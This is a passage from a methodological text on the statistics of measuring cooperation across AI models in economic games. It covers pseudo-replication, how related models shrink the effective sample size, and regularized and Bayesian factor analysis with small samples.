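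Repeated runs also leave N unchanged. In this example, the correlation between two games equals their communality. With 30 AI models, the 95 per cent interval for that correlation is −0.22 to 0.48 with one run per game, 0.05 to 0.67 with ten, and 0.17 to 0.73 with unlimited runs. The interval moves upward because chance variation weakens the correlation less as runs are added. More runs can therefore make a real correlation detectable, but they narrow the interval only a little, so the estimate remains imprecise.

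If every run uses the same prompt, the analysis treats the effect of its wording as part of the AI model's stable behavior. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) cites research in which trivial changes to prompts, such as extra spaces or different punctuation, moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Ten runs of one prompt can therefore look highly reliable but provide little evidence of how the model would respond to a paraphrase. If the runs use several wordings, the effects of wording vary across runs and average out.

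### Runs, prompts and personas as extra rows

A researcher with 30 AI models and 20 runs of each could also enter every run as its own row, making a table of 600 rows. If the scores barely change between runs, this amounts to copying each row 20 times. A correlation of 0.40 stays at 0.40, but its reported 95 per cent interval becomes 0.33 to 0.47, instead of the 0.05 to 0.66 calculated from 30 AI models. Ecologists call this mistake pseudo-replication. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that it raises the risk of false positives, and advises researchers to plan sample sizes around independent units instead of the raw number of observations.

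When scores vary between runs, the extra rows add variation within each AI model. If the games take place in separate conversations, chance variation in one game is unrelated to chance variation in another, so pairing the seventh run of a trust game with the seventh run of a public goods game is arbitrary and adds only noise to the correlation.

Personas cause a different problem, because a persona can affect all the games together. An instruction to act as a generous neighbor will probably raise cooperation in every game, and one to act as a ruthless trader will probably lower it. Suppose a study tests 25 AI models with 40 personas each. Differences between AI models make up 20 per cent of the variance in each game and are uncorrelated across games. Within each AI model, the personas make the games correlate at 0.6. The pooled correlation across the 1,000 rows is then 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, with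 a nominal interval of 0.43 to 0.53. This is good evidence that personas shift the games together, but the factor would appear even if all 25 AI models were identical.

Milička (2024), in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, recommends using diverse personas to study a single language model, but notes that personas simulated on the same model are not independent. He considers it safe to generalize the results to that model with the same settings and similar prompts. Supporting a claim about differences between AI models requires data from more models.

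### How AI models are related

The AI models are not fully independent either. Some start from the same weights, the numbers that a neural network learns in training. Many learn from the same collections of web text, and some learn from the output of older AI models, either because a developer planned it (distillation) or because that output is now common on the web. Each company also trains its models according to the same policies on how they should behave.

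Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) developed a test for shared weights in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. Reordering a network's hidden units along with their connections doesn't change its output. Similar units therefore appear in unrelated positions when two AI models began from different random weights, but tend to appear in the same position when one model descends from the other. The test pairs the most similar units and checks whether their positions agree.

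Among 21 AI models with the same architecture, from six family trees, the test identified all 69 related pairs out of 210. The p-values were too small for the computer to represent, even for a descendant that had undergone extensive further training. The test also confirmed that a leaked model from the French company Mistral derived from Meta's Llama 2, so AI models from different companies can have the same ancestor.

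The test has two limits for research on cooperation. It needs the weights, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish for their main systems. It also counts two AI models with different initial weights as independent, even if they learned from the same data or one learned from the other's output. Models with shared ancestry do not always behave more alike than independent ones. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama 2's outputs differed more from those of its descendant CodeLlama than from those of some independently trained models.

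Ancestry still helps predict test scores. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) predicted the benchmark results of new AI models from a collection of 2,934, about 60 per cent of which were fine-tuned or merged from others. Predictions from a method that used family links correlated at 0.579 with the actual scores, and simply averaging the scores of an AI model's close relatives gave 0.523. A neural network that instead used architecture, size and type of model reached 0.256. Some of the gap may come from the prediction methods, which differed in more than their use of family links.

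In a family of models based on Qwen 2.5-7B, the average score of close relatives predicted a model's multistep reasoning well (0.612) and its instruction following poorly (0.175). Tamura and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning and merging change instruction following more than multistep reasoning. Cooperation may behave like instruction following if it depends mostly on the later stages of training. Company policy could then matter more than the original weights.

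Studies have found that errors are strongly correlated between AI models from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions, while those of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine AI models from seven families classify the relation between pairs of sentences. Their errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so a majority vote was about as informative as 2.2 independent votes.

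The figure of 2.2 for nine AI models can't be used as the N of a factor analysis. It is based on correlations across questions, which are high because some questions mislead nearly every AI model. A factor analysis subtracts the average of each column, which removes whatever all the AI models have in common. If every pair of AI models were equally alike, the correlations among games would be as precise as they are with independent units, but information is lost when some pairs are more alike than others.

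The evidence for this uneven resemblance is more mixed. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice questions that both AI models in a pair had answered incorrectly. Among 349 AI models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with the 13 per cent that guessing would give. A shared company added about 7 percentage points and a shared architecture about 8. Among 71 AI models on another leaderboard, a shared company added only about 2 points. Yet one pair on that leaderboard, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer more than 99 per cent of the time, although the two models have no publicly stated link. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference between same-family pairs and other pairs when the task was estimating quantities.

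All these studies measured errors on questions with correct answers. Affonso reports that the company that made a model explains more of the variance in cooperation and trust than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation does. Similarity between models from the same company may therefore matter more for games than for exam questions.

### The effective sample size

The statistician Leslie Kish introduced the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an estimate. It depends on the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of a score's variance that lies between groups. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the design effect for an average as about $1 + (B-1) \times \text{ICC}$ when each group has $B$ members.

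For a correlation, the increase depends on both scores. Take two unrelated games whose scores $x$ and $y$ have mean 0 and variance 1. Their sample covariance $c$ is the average of the products $x_i y_i$ over the $N$ AI models, and its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(c) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} E[x_i x_j]\,E[y_i y_j]$$

When $i$ and $j$ are the same AI model, the term in the sum is 1. When they are two AI models from the same company, it is $\text{ICC}_1 \times \text{ICC}_2$. When they come from different companies, it is 0. Adding these up gives $1/N$, the variance for independent units, multiplied by

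$$1 + (m-1) \times \text{ICC}_1 \times \text{ICC}_2$$

Here $m$ is the size-weighted mean group size, $\sum n_g^2/N$, where $n_g$ is the number of AI models from company $g$. Dividing $N$ by this factor gives the effective sample size. In the table with 20 identical runs of each AI model, each model takes the place of a company and its runs take the place of the company's models. Then $m$ is 20 and both ICCs are 1, so the effective sample size is 600/20 = 30, the number of distinct AI models.

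Affonso's 25 AI models come in groups of 8, 6, 6, 2, 1, 1 and 1. The squares of these group sizes add up to 143, so $m$ is 143/25 = 5.72. The plain average group size, 3.57, understates how many AI models have close relatives in the table. If both ICCs are 0.5, the inflation factor is 1 + 4.72 × 0.25 = 2.18, and the effective sample size is 25/2.18, or about 11.

| ICC of both games | Variance inflation | Effective sample size | Smallest correlation distinguishable from zero |
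|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 25 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 1.42 | 18 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 2.18 | 11 | 0.59 |
| 0.7 | 3.31 | 8 | 0.73 |

Larger chance correlations also spread out the eigenvalues of unrelated games. With ten games, the standard deviation of the eigenvalues rises from about 0.6 for 25 independent AI models to about 0.9 when both ICCs are 0.5, so the threshold in ordinary parallel analysis is too low.

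The penalty is small if either game has a low ICC. Affonso found no systematic company effect on coordination, so shared ancestry should hardly affect a correlation between a coordination game and a trust game. Shared ancestry matters most for correlations among the cooperation games, and a general cooperative factor has to explain those correlations.

The ICC is hard to estimate. A rough calculation from Affonso's cooperation rates for 18 AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google puts it at about 0.3, but with only three companies, the 95 per cent interval runs from zero to above 0.9. A study can therefore rarely correct its sample size with an ICC estimated from its own data, and reporting results for several plausible values is more honest.

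The formula also assumes that the two games are unrelated in the population, so it is better suited to testing whether a correlation is zero than to putting an interval around a large one. It treats AI models from different companies as independent and assumes the same resemblance within every company. But Anthropic's four frontier models cooperated at nearly identical rates, between 69.0 and 71.5 per cent, while OpenAI's eight ranged from 1.5 to 53.7 per cent. Some pairs within a company are near-copies, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended reasoning, which differed by half a percentage point. The Fisher intervals behind the last column of the table are only rough when seven companies supply all the data.

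### How three companies can produce a general factor

Differences between companies can also create a factor. The table below gives invented cooperation rates, in per cent, for twelve AI models from three companies.

| Company | AI model | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| X | 2 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| X | 3 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| X | 4 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
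| Y | 5 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Y | 6 | 55 | 35 | 35 |
| Y | 7 | 35 | 55 | 35 |
| Y | 8 | 35 | 35 | 55 |
| Z | 9 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Z | 10 | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Z | 11 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Z | 12 | 60 | 60 | 80 |

Within each company, the correlation between every pair of games is zero. Knowing that one of company X's models cooperates more than the company's other models in the prisoner's dilemma does not help predict whether it also trusts more. But the company averages are 20, 45 and 70 in every game. The variance is 417 between companies and 100 within them, so across all twelve AI models each pair of games correlates at 417/517 = 0.81. The first eigenvalue is 2.61 out of 3, and every game loads 0.90 on a single factor.

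The pattern may well be real. Company Z could have trained its AI models to cooperate in general, and the factor would then describe the effect of that training. But the evidence comes from three companies, however many AI models each releases. Even if two games were unrelated, three companies would have a one-in-six chance of falling in the same order on both.

With few companies, a strong first factor can appear even when the company averages in different games are unrelated. The averages of three companies can differ in at most two independent dimensions, so one dimension must hold at least half of the variance between companies. If half the variance in each of ten games lies between the three companies, that variance totals 5, and the first eigenvalue is at least 2.5. This is about the threshold that parallel analysis sets for ten games and 30 AI models. But the loadings would usually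 have mixed signs, so the factor would not look like a general one.

Mixing unlike groups causes similar errors in other measurements. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured how strongly an AI model's repeated judgments of the same answer agree. When the calculation pooled correct and incorrect answers, the repeated judgments of two reasoning models appeared much more strongly correlated than those of the other models. The difference disappeared when the calculation separated correct from incorrect answers.

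General capability could produce a factor in the same way, even without any grouping by company. Most games require an AI model to follow the rules, remember earlier rounds and work out what the other player is likely to do. Suppose capability correlates at 0.7 with the cooperation rate in every game, and the games have nothing else in common. The cooperation rates in any two games then correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and a factor analysis finds a single factor, which is capability, with loadings of 0.7.

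A researcher can check for this by correlating the games after controlling for a capability score. In this example, the remaining correlation would be zero if the score measured capability perfectly. If the score's reliability were 0.8, a correlation of 0.16 would remain, which could be mistaken for a weak cooperative factor. Controlling for capability can also remove variance that reflects cooperativeness. If more capable AI models cooperate because they understand the long-term benefits, the shared variance belongs to both traits, and a researcher cannot tell from the correlations how to divide it.

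Kim and colleagues give some reason to think capability could be a common cause. More accurate AI models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On the leaderboard with 71 AI models, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5 points more agreement, over twice the effect of a shared company. Affonso's results are mixed. Anthropic's frontier models cooperated about 30 percentage points more than its cheaper ones, but OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated far less than the older GPT-4o Mini.

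Training models to give agreeable answers is another possible common cause. Lin describes how it can reduce the differences between questionnaire items and inflate their correlations, so that items meant to measure several traits appear to measure only one.

### Sample or census

A confidence interval describes how much an estimate would vary if the researcher drew new samples from the same population. Drawing new samples is easy to picture with people, but with AI models it is less clear what the population is, and the interval depends on how the researcher defines that population.

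If the population is the frontier AI models available on a given day, a study may have tested most of them. Suppose it tested 25 of 30. The usual correction for sampling from a small population multiplies the standard error by √(5/29) = 0.42, so the interval around a correlation of 0.40 shrinks from 0.01–0.69 to about 0.25–0.53. If the study included all 30, there would be no sampling error, only measurement error. A correlation of 0.40 would then describe those 30 models as they are, including any effect of their shared ancestry.

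Most claims about a cooperative factor extend beyond the existing AI models to others that companies could have built with similar methods. The full interval applies to this wider population. So does the correction for relatedness, because a company's policy could also have been different. But the existing models were not drawn at random, so the interval is valid only to the extent that they resemble random draws from the models that could exist.

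An interval estimated from current models does not cover the next generation, because companies can change their training between releases. Cooperation fell in OpenAI's small models and rose in Google's, which reversed the two companies' ranking. If the ranking reversed in the prisoner's dilemma but not in bargaining games, a positive correlation between those games could become negative, even though the original estimate was sound. Milička doubts that testing can establish claims about all language models, because the models are related and the field changes quickly.

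The games raise the same issue, because a researcher usually wants to generalize beyond the ones in the study. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) cites a 1973 warning by the psychologist Herbert Clark. In his example, one experimenter finds that people do better on a set of nouns than on a set of verbs, and another finds the opposite with different words. Both results are statistically significant and would replicate with new participants, but neither supports a claim about nouns and verbs in general. Similarly, ten public goods games with slightly different payoffs could produce a strong factor from which we learn little about trust or bargaining.

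### Checks for related AI models

The simplest check is to subtract each company's average from its AI models' scores and correlate what is left. In the constructed table, this reduces every correlation from 0.81 to zero. If a factor remains after the subtraction, the games also vary together among AI models from the same company. The check uses one degree of freedom per company, so with 25 AI models from seven companies the correlations are about as precise as they would be with 19 independent units. The interval around a correlation of 0.40 then runs from −0.07 to 0.72. Companies with a single AI model contribute nothing. The check also removes any real tendency of one company's AI models to cooperate more than another's, so finding no factor does not rule out one that comes entirely from company policy.

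Repeating the analysis with one company left out at a time takes little work and shows whether the result depends on a single company. Affonso found that AI models from different companies reasoned less alike than AI models from the same company, by a ratio of 1.33. The ratio fell to 1.0 without Anthropic, so the pattern depended on that one company. But a factor can pass this check and still reflect only differences between companies. In the constructed table, for example, the correlation is 0.61 when either company X or company Z is left out and 0.86 when company Y is left out.

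A stricter version tests predictions on the omitted company's models. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) did this for benchmark scores, fitting the predictions on all model families but one and testing them on the remaining family, because scores can be highly correlated within a family. For games, a researcher could estimate the loadings without OpenAI's models and then check how well those loadings predict some of the OpenAI models' scores from their other scores.

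Permutation tests can also allow for grouping if the researcher moves whole companies instead of individual AI models. The researcher keeps each company's scores in one game together, assigns them to another company of the same size, and recalculates the correlation with a second game. The constructed table has only six possible arrangements, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/6, or 0.17, even though the correlation is 0.81. Affonso's group sizes allow swaps only between the two companies with six AI models and among the three with one, which gives 12 arrangements and a smallest possible p-value of 0.08. Replacing each company with its average avoids the problem of unequal sizes, but with only seven units left, a correlation must reach about 0.75 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. It also gives one AI model from a small developer as much weight as eight from OpenAI.

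Multilevel factor analysis estimates one set of loadings for differences between companies and another for differences within them. In principle this is the most informative approach, because it can show whether the same factor appears at both levels. It suits data with many groups, such as pupils in a hundred schools. With ten games and seven companies, the researcher would have to estimate 45 between-company correlations from seven sets of averages. The within-company results would provide much the same information as the company-centred correlations.

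All of these checks treat a company as a single group, although some of its AI models are more closely related than others. Linguists face a similar problem. *Computational Typology* (2025) explains that giving each language family its own average captures only part of the relatedness, and that researchers increasingly use phylogenetic methods from biology. These methods start from a family tree whose branch lengths show how far apart any two members are. They use it to calculate how similar each pair should be through inheritance alone, and give close relatives less weight. To extend the derivation of the effective sample size to this case, the researcher replaces the ICCs with the expected similarity of each pair of AI models.

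Yax and colleagues built such a tree for AI models without access to their weights. They gave each AI model 128 fragments of text, 32 times each, and recorded the first four characters of every continuation. The method placed two AI models closer together the more often they continued a fragment in the same way. Applied to 111 open and 45 closed AI models, it recovered most of the known family relationships, using about 4,000 short queries per model.

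A tree like this still fits AI models imperfectly. Developers merge AI models from different branches and train new ones on the output of competitors' models, so an AI model can have several parents, which a tree cannot represent. The distances also come from behavior, which can be a poor guide to ancestry, as with CodeLlama. If AI models that cooperate alike also happen to write alike, correcting for these distances could remove part of the cooperative factor. The correction also assumes that cooperation changes gradually along the branches, but in the OpenAI and Google models it changed sharply within a few releases.

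## Regularized and Bayesian estimation

An estimate from thirty AI models can go wrong in two ways. It can be too high or too low on average, which statisticians call bias, or it can vary widely from one sample to the next. For an estimate $\hat\theta$ of a true value $\theta$, the expected squared error combines both:

$$E[(\hat\theta-\theta)^2] = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Regularized methods add some bias to reduce variance by more. Suppose two games correlate at 0.25 in the population. In a sample of 30 AI models, the observed correlation is typically off by 0.17. If a researcher multiplies every observed correlation by 0.67, the results are too low on average, but the typical error falls to 0.14. If the true correlation is 0.81, the same multiplication makes the estimate worse, because it adds a bias of 0.27 to a correlation that was typically off by only 0.06.

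### Shrinking the correlation matrix

The simplest regularized method applies this idea to the whole correlation matrix $R$. It mixes $R$ with the identity matrix $I$, which has 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else:

$$R_\delta = (1-\delta)R + \delta I$$

Shrinking a correlation matrix toward the identity matrix moves every correlation toward zero and leaves the diagonal at 1. With $\delta = 0.3$, a correlation of 0.40 becomes 0.28. Each eigenvalue $e$ becomes $(1-\delta)e + \delta$, so none can be smaller than $\delta$. In Affonso's table of 25 AI models and 38 games, at least 14 eigenvalues are 0. They would all become 0.3, and the matrix would be invertible, so a program could fit a factor model by maximum likelihood. Yuan and Chan's remedy would add 1.52 to the diagonal of this table's correlation matrix. Apart from scale, this is the same as shrinking with $\delta = 0.60$, but their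 method later subtracts the 1.52 from the unique variances.

Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf worked out how to choose $\delta$ so that the expected squared error is as small as possible. If $\rho_{jk}$ is the true correlation between two games and $v_{jk}$ is the sampling variance of the observed one, the best value for a correlation matrix is about

$$\delta = \frac{\sum v_{jk}}{\sum (v_{jk} + \rho_{jk}^2)}$$

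For 30 AI models, $\delta$ is 0.01 if every game loads 0.9 on a single factor, 0.08 if every game loads 0.7, and 0.33 if every game loads 0.5. If the games are unrelated, $\delta$ is 1, which removes the correlations entirely. A researcher has to estimate the sums from the same sample, so the chosen $\delta$ is uncertain too.

Shrinkage toward the identity helps a factor analysis mainly by allowing methods that need an inverse to run. If the researcher extracts one factor by least squares, multiplying every correlation by $1-\delta$ multiplies every loading by $\sqrt{1-\delta}$. With $\delta = 0.33$, loadings of 0.5 become 0.41. The factor looks weaker, but the games keep the same relative loadings, including any errors in them. *The Spectral Condition Number Plot for Regularization Parameter Determination* (2016) includes an example analysis that uses a related formula with the same identity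 target. It searches a grid of 10,000 candidate penalties, then extracts two factors from the regularized matrix.

A researcher could instead shrink every correlation toward the average correlation. This reduces the differences between pairs of games, which are mostly noise in a small sample, and doesn't weaken the factor. But one general factor with equal loadings predicts equal correlations, so this shrinkage makes the data look more like a single factor. In the earlier example, ten games load on two factors that correlate at 0.7, and games correlate at 0.5 within a factor and at 0.35 between factors. Moving all correlations halfway toward their average of 0.42 gives 0.46 and 0.38, so the factors appear to correlate at 0.38/0.46, or about 0.84. Moving them halfway toward zero gives 0.25 and 0.175, which leaves the correlation between the factors at 0.7.

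### Regularized exploratory factor analysis

Sunho Jung and Yoshio Takane proposed a different economy in 2008. Ordinary factor analysis of ten games has to estimate ten unique variances, and errors in these cause Heywood cases. Regularized exploratory factor analysis estimates a single number in their place. The least-squares version works as follows:

1. Calculate a tentative unique variance for each game in one step. A common choice is the share of the game's variance that a regression on all the other games fails to predict.
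2. Assume that the true unique variances are these tentative values multiplied by one number, $\kappa$, which is the same for every game.
3. Find the $\kappa$ that gives the best fit to the correlations.
4. Subtract the rescaled unique variances from the diagonal of the correlation matrix, and calculate the loadings from the largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors.

The assumption in the second step adds the bias. Suppose five games load 0.8 on a factor and five load 0.3, so their true unique variances are 0.36 and 0.91. Even in the population, the tentative values are 0.43 and 0.92, so $\kappa$ would have to be 0.83 for the strong games and 0.99 for the weak ones. A compromise of 0.9 gives unique variances of 0.39 and 0.83, which makes the weak games' estimated communality 0.17, almost twice the true value of 0.09. If all ten games load equally, the assumption is exactly right.

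With more games than AI models, the regression in the first step leaves no residual variance in the sample, so it needs a shrunken correlation matrix. The simplest alternative is to give every game the same tentative value.

*Regularized Exploratory Bifactor Analysis With Small Sample Sizes* (2020) compared the regularized method with unweighted least squares, the usual choice for small samples, at 10, 20, 30 and 50 units. The simulated populations had a general factor and two or four group factors, with four or eight indicators per group factor. The loadings were 0.40, 0.55 or 0.70 before the transformation to a bifactor structure. The regularized method never gave an improper solution, while least squares gave one in about 80 per cent of samples with 10 units, about 20 per cent of those with 20 units, and none of those with 30 or 50.

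Averaged over all conditions, the typical error in a general-factor loading was 0.15 for the regularized method and 0.17 for least squares. If errors shrink with the square root of N, a study of 30 AI models would get roughly the same improvement by adding eight more. The gain was largest when loadings were 0.40. The simulation probably understates the gain, because it replaced samples in which least squares gave improper solutions. But the simulated populations contained no minor influences such as those prompt formats may cause. Average congruence reached 0.85, the simulation's standard for fair similarity, only with about 30 or more units.

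Jung's earlier simulation, *Exploratory factor analysis with small sample sizes*, found that the regularized method recovered the structure better than least squares when there were many factors, but worse when there were few. In the bifactor study, by contrast, the regularized method had its clearest advantage in recovering the general factor when there were only two group factors. The studies analyzed different structures, so both results may be right. But the single factor of interest here is closer to Jung's case of few factors, where least squares did better. The case for the regularized method over maximum likelihood is strongest when N is below 50 and the correlation matrix is nearly singular.

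*Evaluation of a conceptual framework for predicting navigation performance in virtual reality* uses the method. The researchers averaged each person's scores over five repetitions of eight tasks and used permutation tests to choose the number of factors, a design that would be easy to apply to AI models. They describe the method's loadings as unbiased, which is true only if the tentative unique variances have the right ratios.

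Waller's *Regularized Factor Analysis* provides an R function that needs only a correlation matrix, so a researcher can run both methods in minutes. With thirty AI models and one factor, any large difference between the two sets of loadings would suggest that neither is reliable.

### Penalties on the loadings

Other methods leave the unique variances free and charge the analysis for large loadings. If $F$ measures the misfit between the observed and predicted correlations, the program minimizes

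$$F + \tau \sum |\lambda_{jm}|$$

where $\lambda_{jm}$ is the loading of game $j$ on factor $m$ and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. Statisticians call this the lasso. It sets small loadings to exactly zero. The ridge penalty adds up squared loadings instead, which makes them all smaller but rarely zero. Jacobucci (2017), in *regsem*, describes software that applies both penalties to factor analysis and related models. When researchers apply a lasso to the direct links between games instead of to loadings, they get the graphical lasso, a common method for network models.

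Researchers have mostly tested the lasso on much larger samples. *Computation for Latent Variable Model Estimation* (2020) reports accurate loadings for 80 items and five factors with 1,000 to 4,000 units. The penalty in that simulation was $\sqrt{\ln p/N}$, which is 0.07 for 80 items and 1,000 units. For 38 games and 30 AI models, it would be 0.35. In the simplest case, where the researcher knows every AI model's standing on the factor, the lasso subtracts roughly the penalty from each loading. A loading of 0.5 would shrink to about 0.15, and one of 0.3 would become zero.

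In practice, researchers try many penalties and compare the results. *Estimation of oblique structure via penalized likelihood factor analysis* (2013) gives three criteria for choosing among them, each of which adds a fixed amount for every nonzero loading. With 30 AI models, that amount is 2 for the Akaike information criterion (AIC), 3.4 for the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) and 4.4 for a stricter version of the AIC. In the same simple case, the AIC keeps a loading if its estimate is above about 0.25, and the BIC keeps it if the estimate is above about 0.33. If a game's true loading is 0.3, its estimate would fall below the BIC threshold in more than half of samples, so a factor that loads weakly on every game could easily appear to load on only some of them.

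Cross-validation, which fits the model to part of the data and checks it on the rest, is no safer. *Covariance-Based Structural Equation Modeling in Small-Sample Settings with $p>n$* (2026) avoids cross-validation because it is unstable in small samples, and warns that other ways of tuning the penalty may be unstable too. With five-fold cross-validation on a sample of 30 AI models, each check uses only six, and some of those may be near-copies of models in the other 24.

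The programs can also fail. In simulations reported in *Exploratory structural equation modeling and the curse of dimensionality*, one penalized method in the Mplus program returned no result for 4,267 of 9,600 data sets and negative unique variances for another 590. A different package failed on only 37. The researchers left out the regsem package because it had trouble converging even in very simple settings.

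More fundamentally, the penalty can determine whether the fitted model has a general factor. In the ten-game example, two factors correlated at 0.7 produce exactly the same correlations between games as a bifactor model in which every game loads 0.59 on a general factor and 0.39 on one of two group factors. The absolute loadings add up to 7.1 for the correlated factors and 9.8 for the bifactor model, so lasso estimation selects the correlated factors however large the sample is. The ridge penalty is the same for both models, because the squared loadings add up to 5 in each.

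Hirose and Terada propose a penalty called the prenet, which multiplies pairs of loadings in the same row of the table. The penalty therefore increases when a game loads on two factors at once. *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection* (2026) notes in its summary of the method that a very large prenet penalty forces each game onto a single factor. No general factor could then exist alongside group factors. With only one factor, there are no pairs to multiply, so the prenet has no effect.

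Nestler and Scharf (2019), in *Should regularization replace simple structure rotation in Exploratory Factor Analysis?*, found a similar bias when many items truly loaded on several factors. Both penalized estimation and ordinary rotation tended to underestimate the secondary loadings and overestimate the correlations between factors. In a study of games, this error would make separate kinds of cooperation look more like a single kind.

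### A prior for one correlation

In Bayesian estimation, the researcher first specifies a prior, which states how plausible each value of a parameter is before the data are considered. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, which measures how well each value explains the data, gives the posterior. Lüdtke, Ulitzsch and Robitzsch (2021) explain in *A Comparison of Penalized Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Markov Chain Monte Carlo* that the logarithm of the prior acts as a penalty on the log-likelihood. The ridge penalty corresponds to a normal prior centered on zero, and the lasso penalty to a more sharply peaked one.

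The effect is easiest to see for one correlation. Suppose two games correlate at 0.40 among 20 independent AI models. On Fisher's scale this is 0.424, with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{17} = 0.243$. Suppose also that the prior on this scale is normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3, so that it puts 95 per cent of its probability on correlations between −0.53 and 0.53. The posterior mean weights the data and the prior by their precisions, which are 1 divided by the variance:

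$$\frac{17 \times 0.424 + 11.1 \times 0}{17 + 11.1} = 0.256$$

The posterior standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{28.1} = 0.189$. Converted back to a correlation, the estimate is 0.25, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.11 to 0.56. The prior's precision is 11.1, so it has the same effect as adding about eleven AI models across which the games are uncorrelated.

| Center of the prior | Standard deviation (Fisher's scale) | Estimate | 95 per cent interval |
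|---|---|---|---|
| No prior | – | 0.40 | −0.05 to 0.72 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.38 | −0.06 to 0.70 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.25 | −0.11 to 0.56 |
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.31 | −0.05 to 0.60 |
| 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.01 to 0.36 |
| 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.05 to 0.66 |

With a prior centered on 0.40, the interval excludes zero, although neither the data nor that prior excludes zero alone (the prior's own interval runs from −0.16 to 0.77). For these data, any prior with a standard deviation of 0.3 and a center above about 0.28 would give an interval that excludes zero. With 576 units, the choice of prior would hardly matter, since the prior centered on zero would lower an observed correlation of 0.40 only to 0.39.

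### Bayesian factor analysis

A Bayesian factor model, which researchers have already fitted to 29 language models, needs a prior for every loading, every unique variance and every correlation between factors. A prior that allows only positive unique variances rules out Heywood cases, which is one reason Bayesian estimation appeals to people with small samples. At N = 30, with two factors, three indicators per factor and loadings of 0.5, Lüdtke and colleagues got a usable solution from ordinary maximum likelihood in only 51 to 57 per cent of samples.

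Most programs approximate the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws thousands of sets of parameter values, drawing more plausible sets more often. Because the sign of a factor is arbitrary, the posterior has two mirror-image peaks. If half of the draws come from each peak, every loading averages zero even when the factor is strong. With two factors, the factors can also switch places between draws, and if every loading is free, infinitely many rotations fit equally well.

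A common solution is to choose one game for each factor and require it to load positively on that factor. This works poorly if the game hardly measures the factor, because the sign of its loading is then mostly due to chance. Another solution is to align the signs, order and rotation of the posterior draws after sampling.

Lüdtke and colleagues restrict all standardized loadings to between 0 and 1, which is reasonable for an established questionnaire whose items all measure the trait in the same direction. In a study of cooperation, this restriction assumes part of the conclusion, because every result will look like a general factor if all loadings must be positive. Even a game that is unrelated to the factor, and has an observed correlation with it of exactly zero among 30 AI models, would get an average loading of about 0.15. A study testing whether the factor is general should allow negative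 loadings for all games except the one that fixes the sign.

Researchers also have to choose how to summarize the posterior. Lüdtke and colleagues illustrate this with a small data set of 30 cases, built so that the best-fitting correlation between two factors is 0.70. With uniform priors, the highest point of the joint posterior is also at 0.70, but the posterior mean is 0.57, because correlations cannot exceed 1 and the posterior has a long tail on the lower side. The table shows their results from repeating the analysis on 1,000 random samples of 30 for each true correlation. To keep the model simple, they assumed equal loadings, which were 0.5 in the population.

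| True correlation between factors | Highest point: average | Highest point: typical error | Posterior mean: average | Posterior mean: typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.33 |

With uniform priors, the highest point of the posterior is the maximum likelihood estimate restricted to possible values. The posterior mean is much more accurate than this estimate when the factors are weakly related and less accurate when they are almost the same. The last two rows matter most for a general cooperative factor, because two kinds of cooperation that correlate at 0.9 would appear, on average, to correlate at 0.62, and a researcher could take them for clearly separate traits.

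When Lüdtke and colleagues used more informative priors centered on the true correlation, the posterior mean's typical error fell to 38 to 50 per cent of the restricted maximum likelihood estimate's error. Researchers with real data cannot count on centering a prior on the right answer, but Lüdtke and colleagues report that mildly wrong priors also helped.

Priors can also loosen confirmatory models, which usually fix a game's loadings on the factors for other kinds of games at exactly zero. In 2012, Bengt Muthén and Tihomir Asparouhov proposed giving these cross-loadings a narrow prior around zero instead. A standard deviation of 0.1, for example, allows values between about −0.2 and 0.2. A trust game can then load slightly on the fairness factor without making the model fit poorly.

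It takes a large sample to outweigh such a prior, because a standard deviation of 0.1 carries about as much weight as data from 100 AI models. With only 30 models, the estimated cross-loading will be small even if the true one is not. If the data point to a cross-loading of 0.30, the estimate will be only about 0.07, compared with 0.26 for 576 units.

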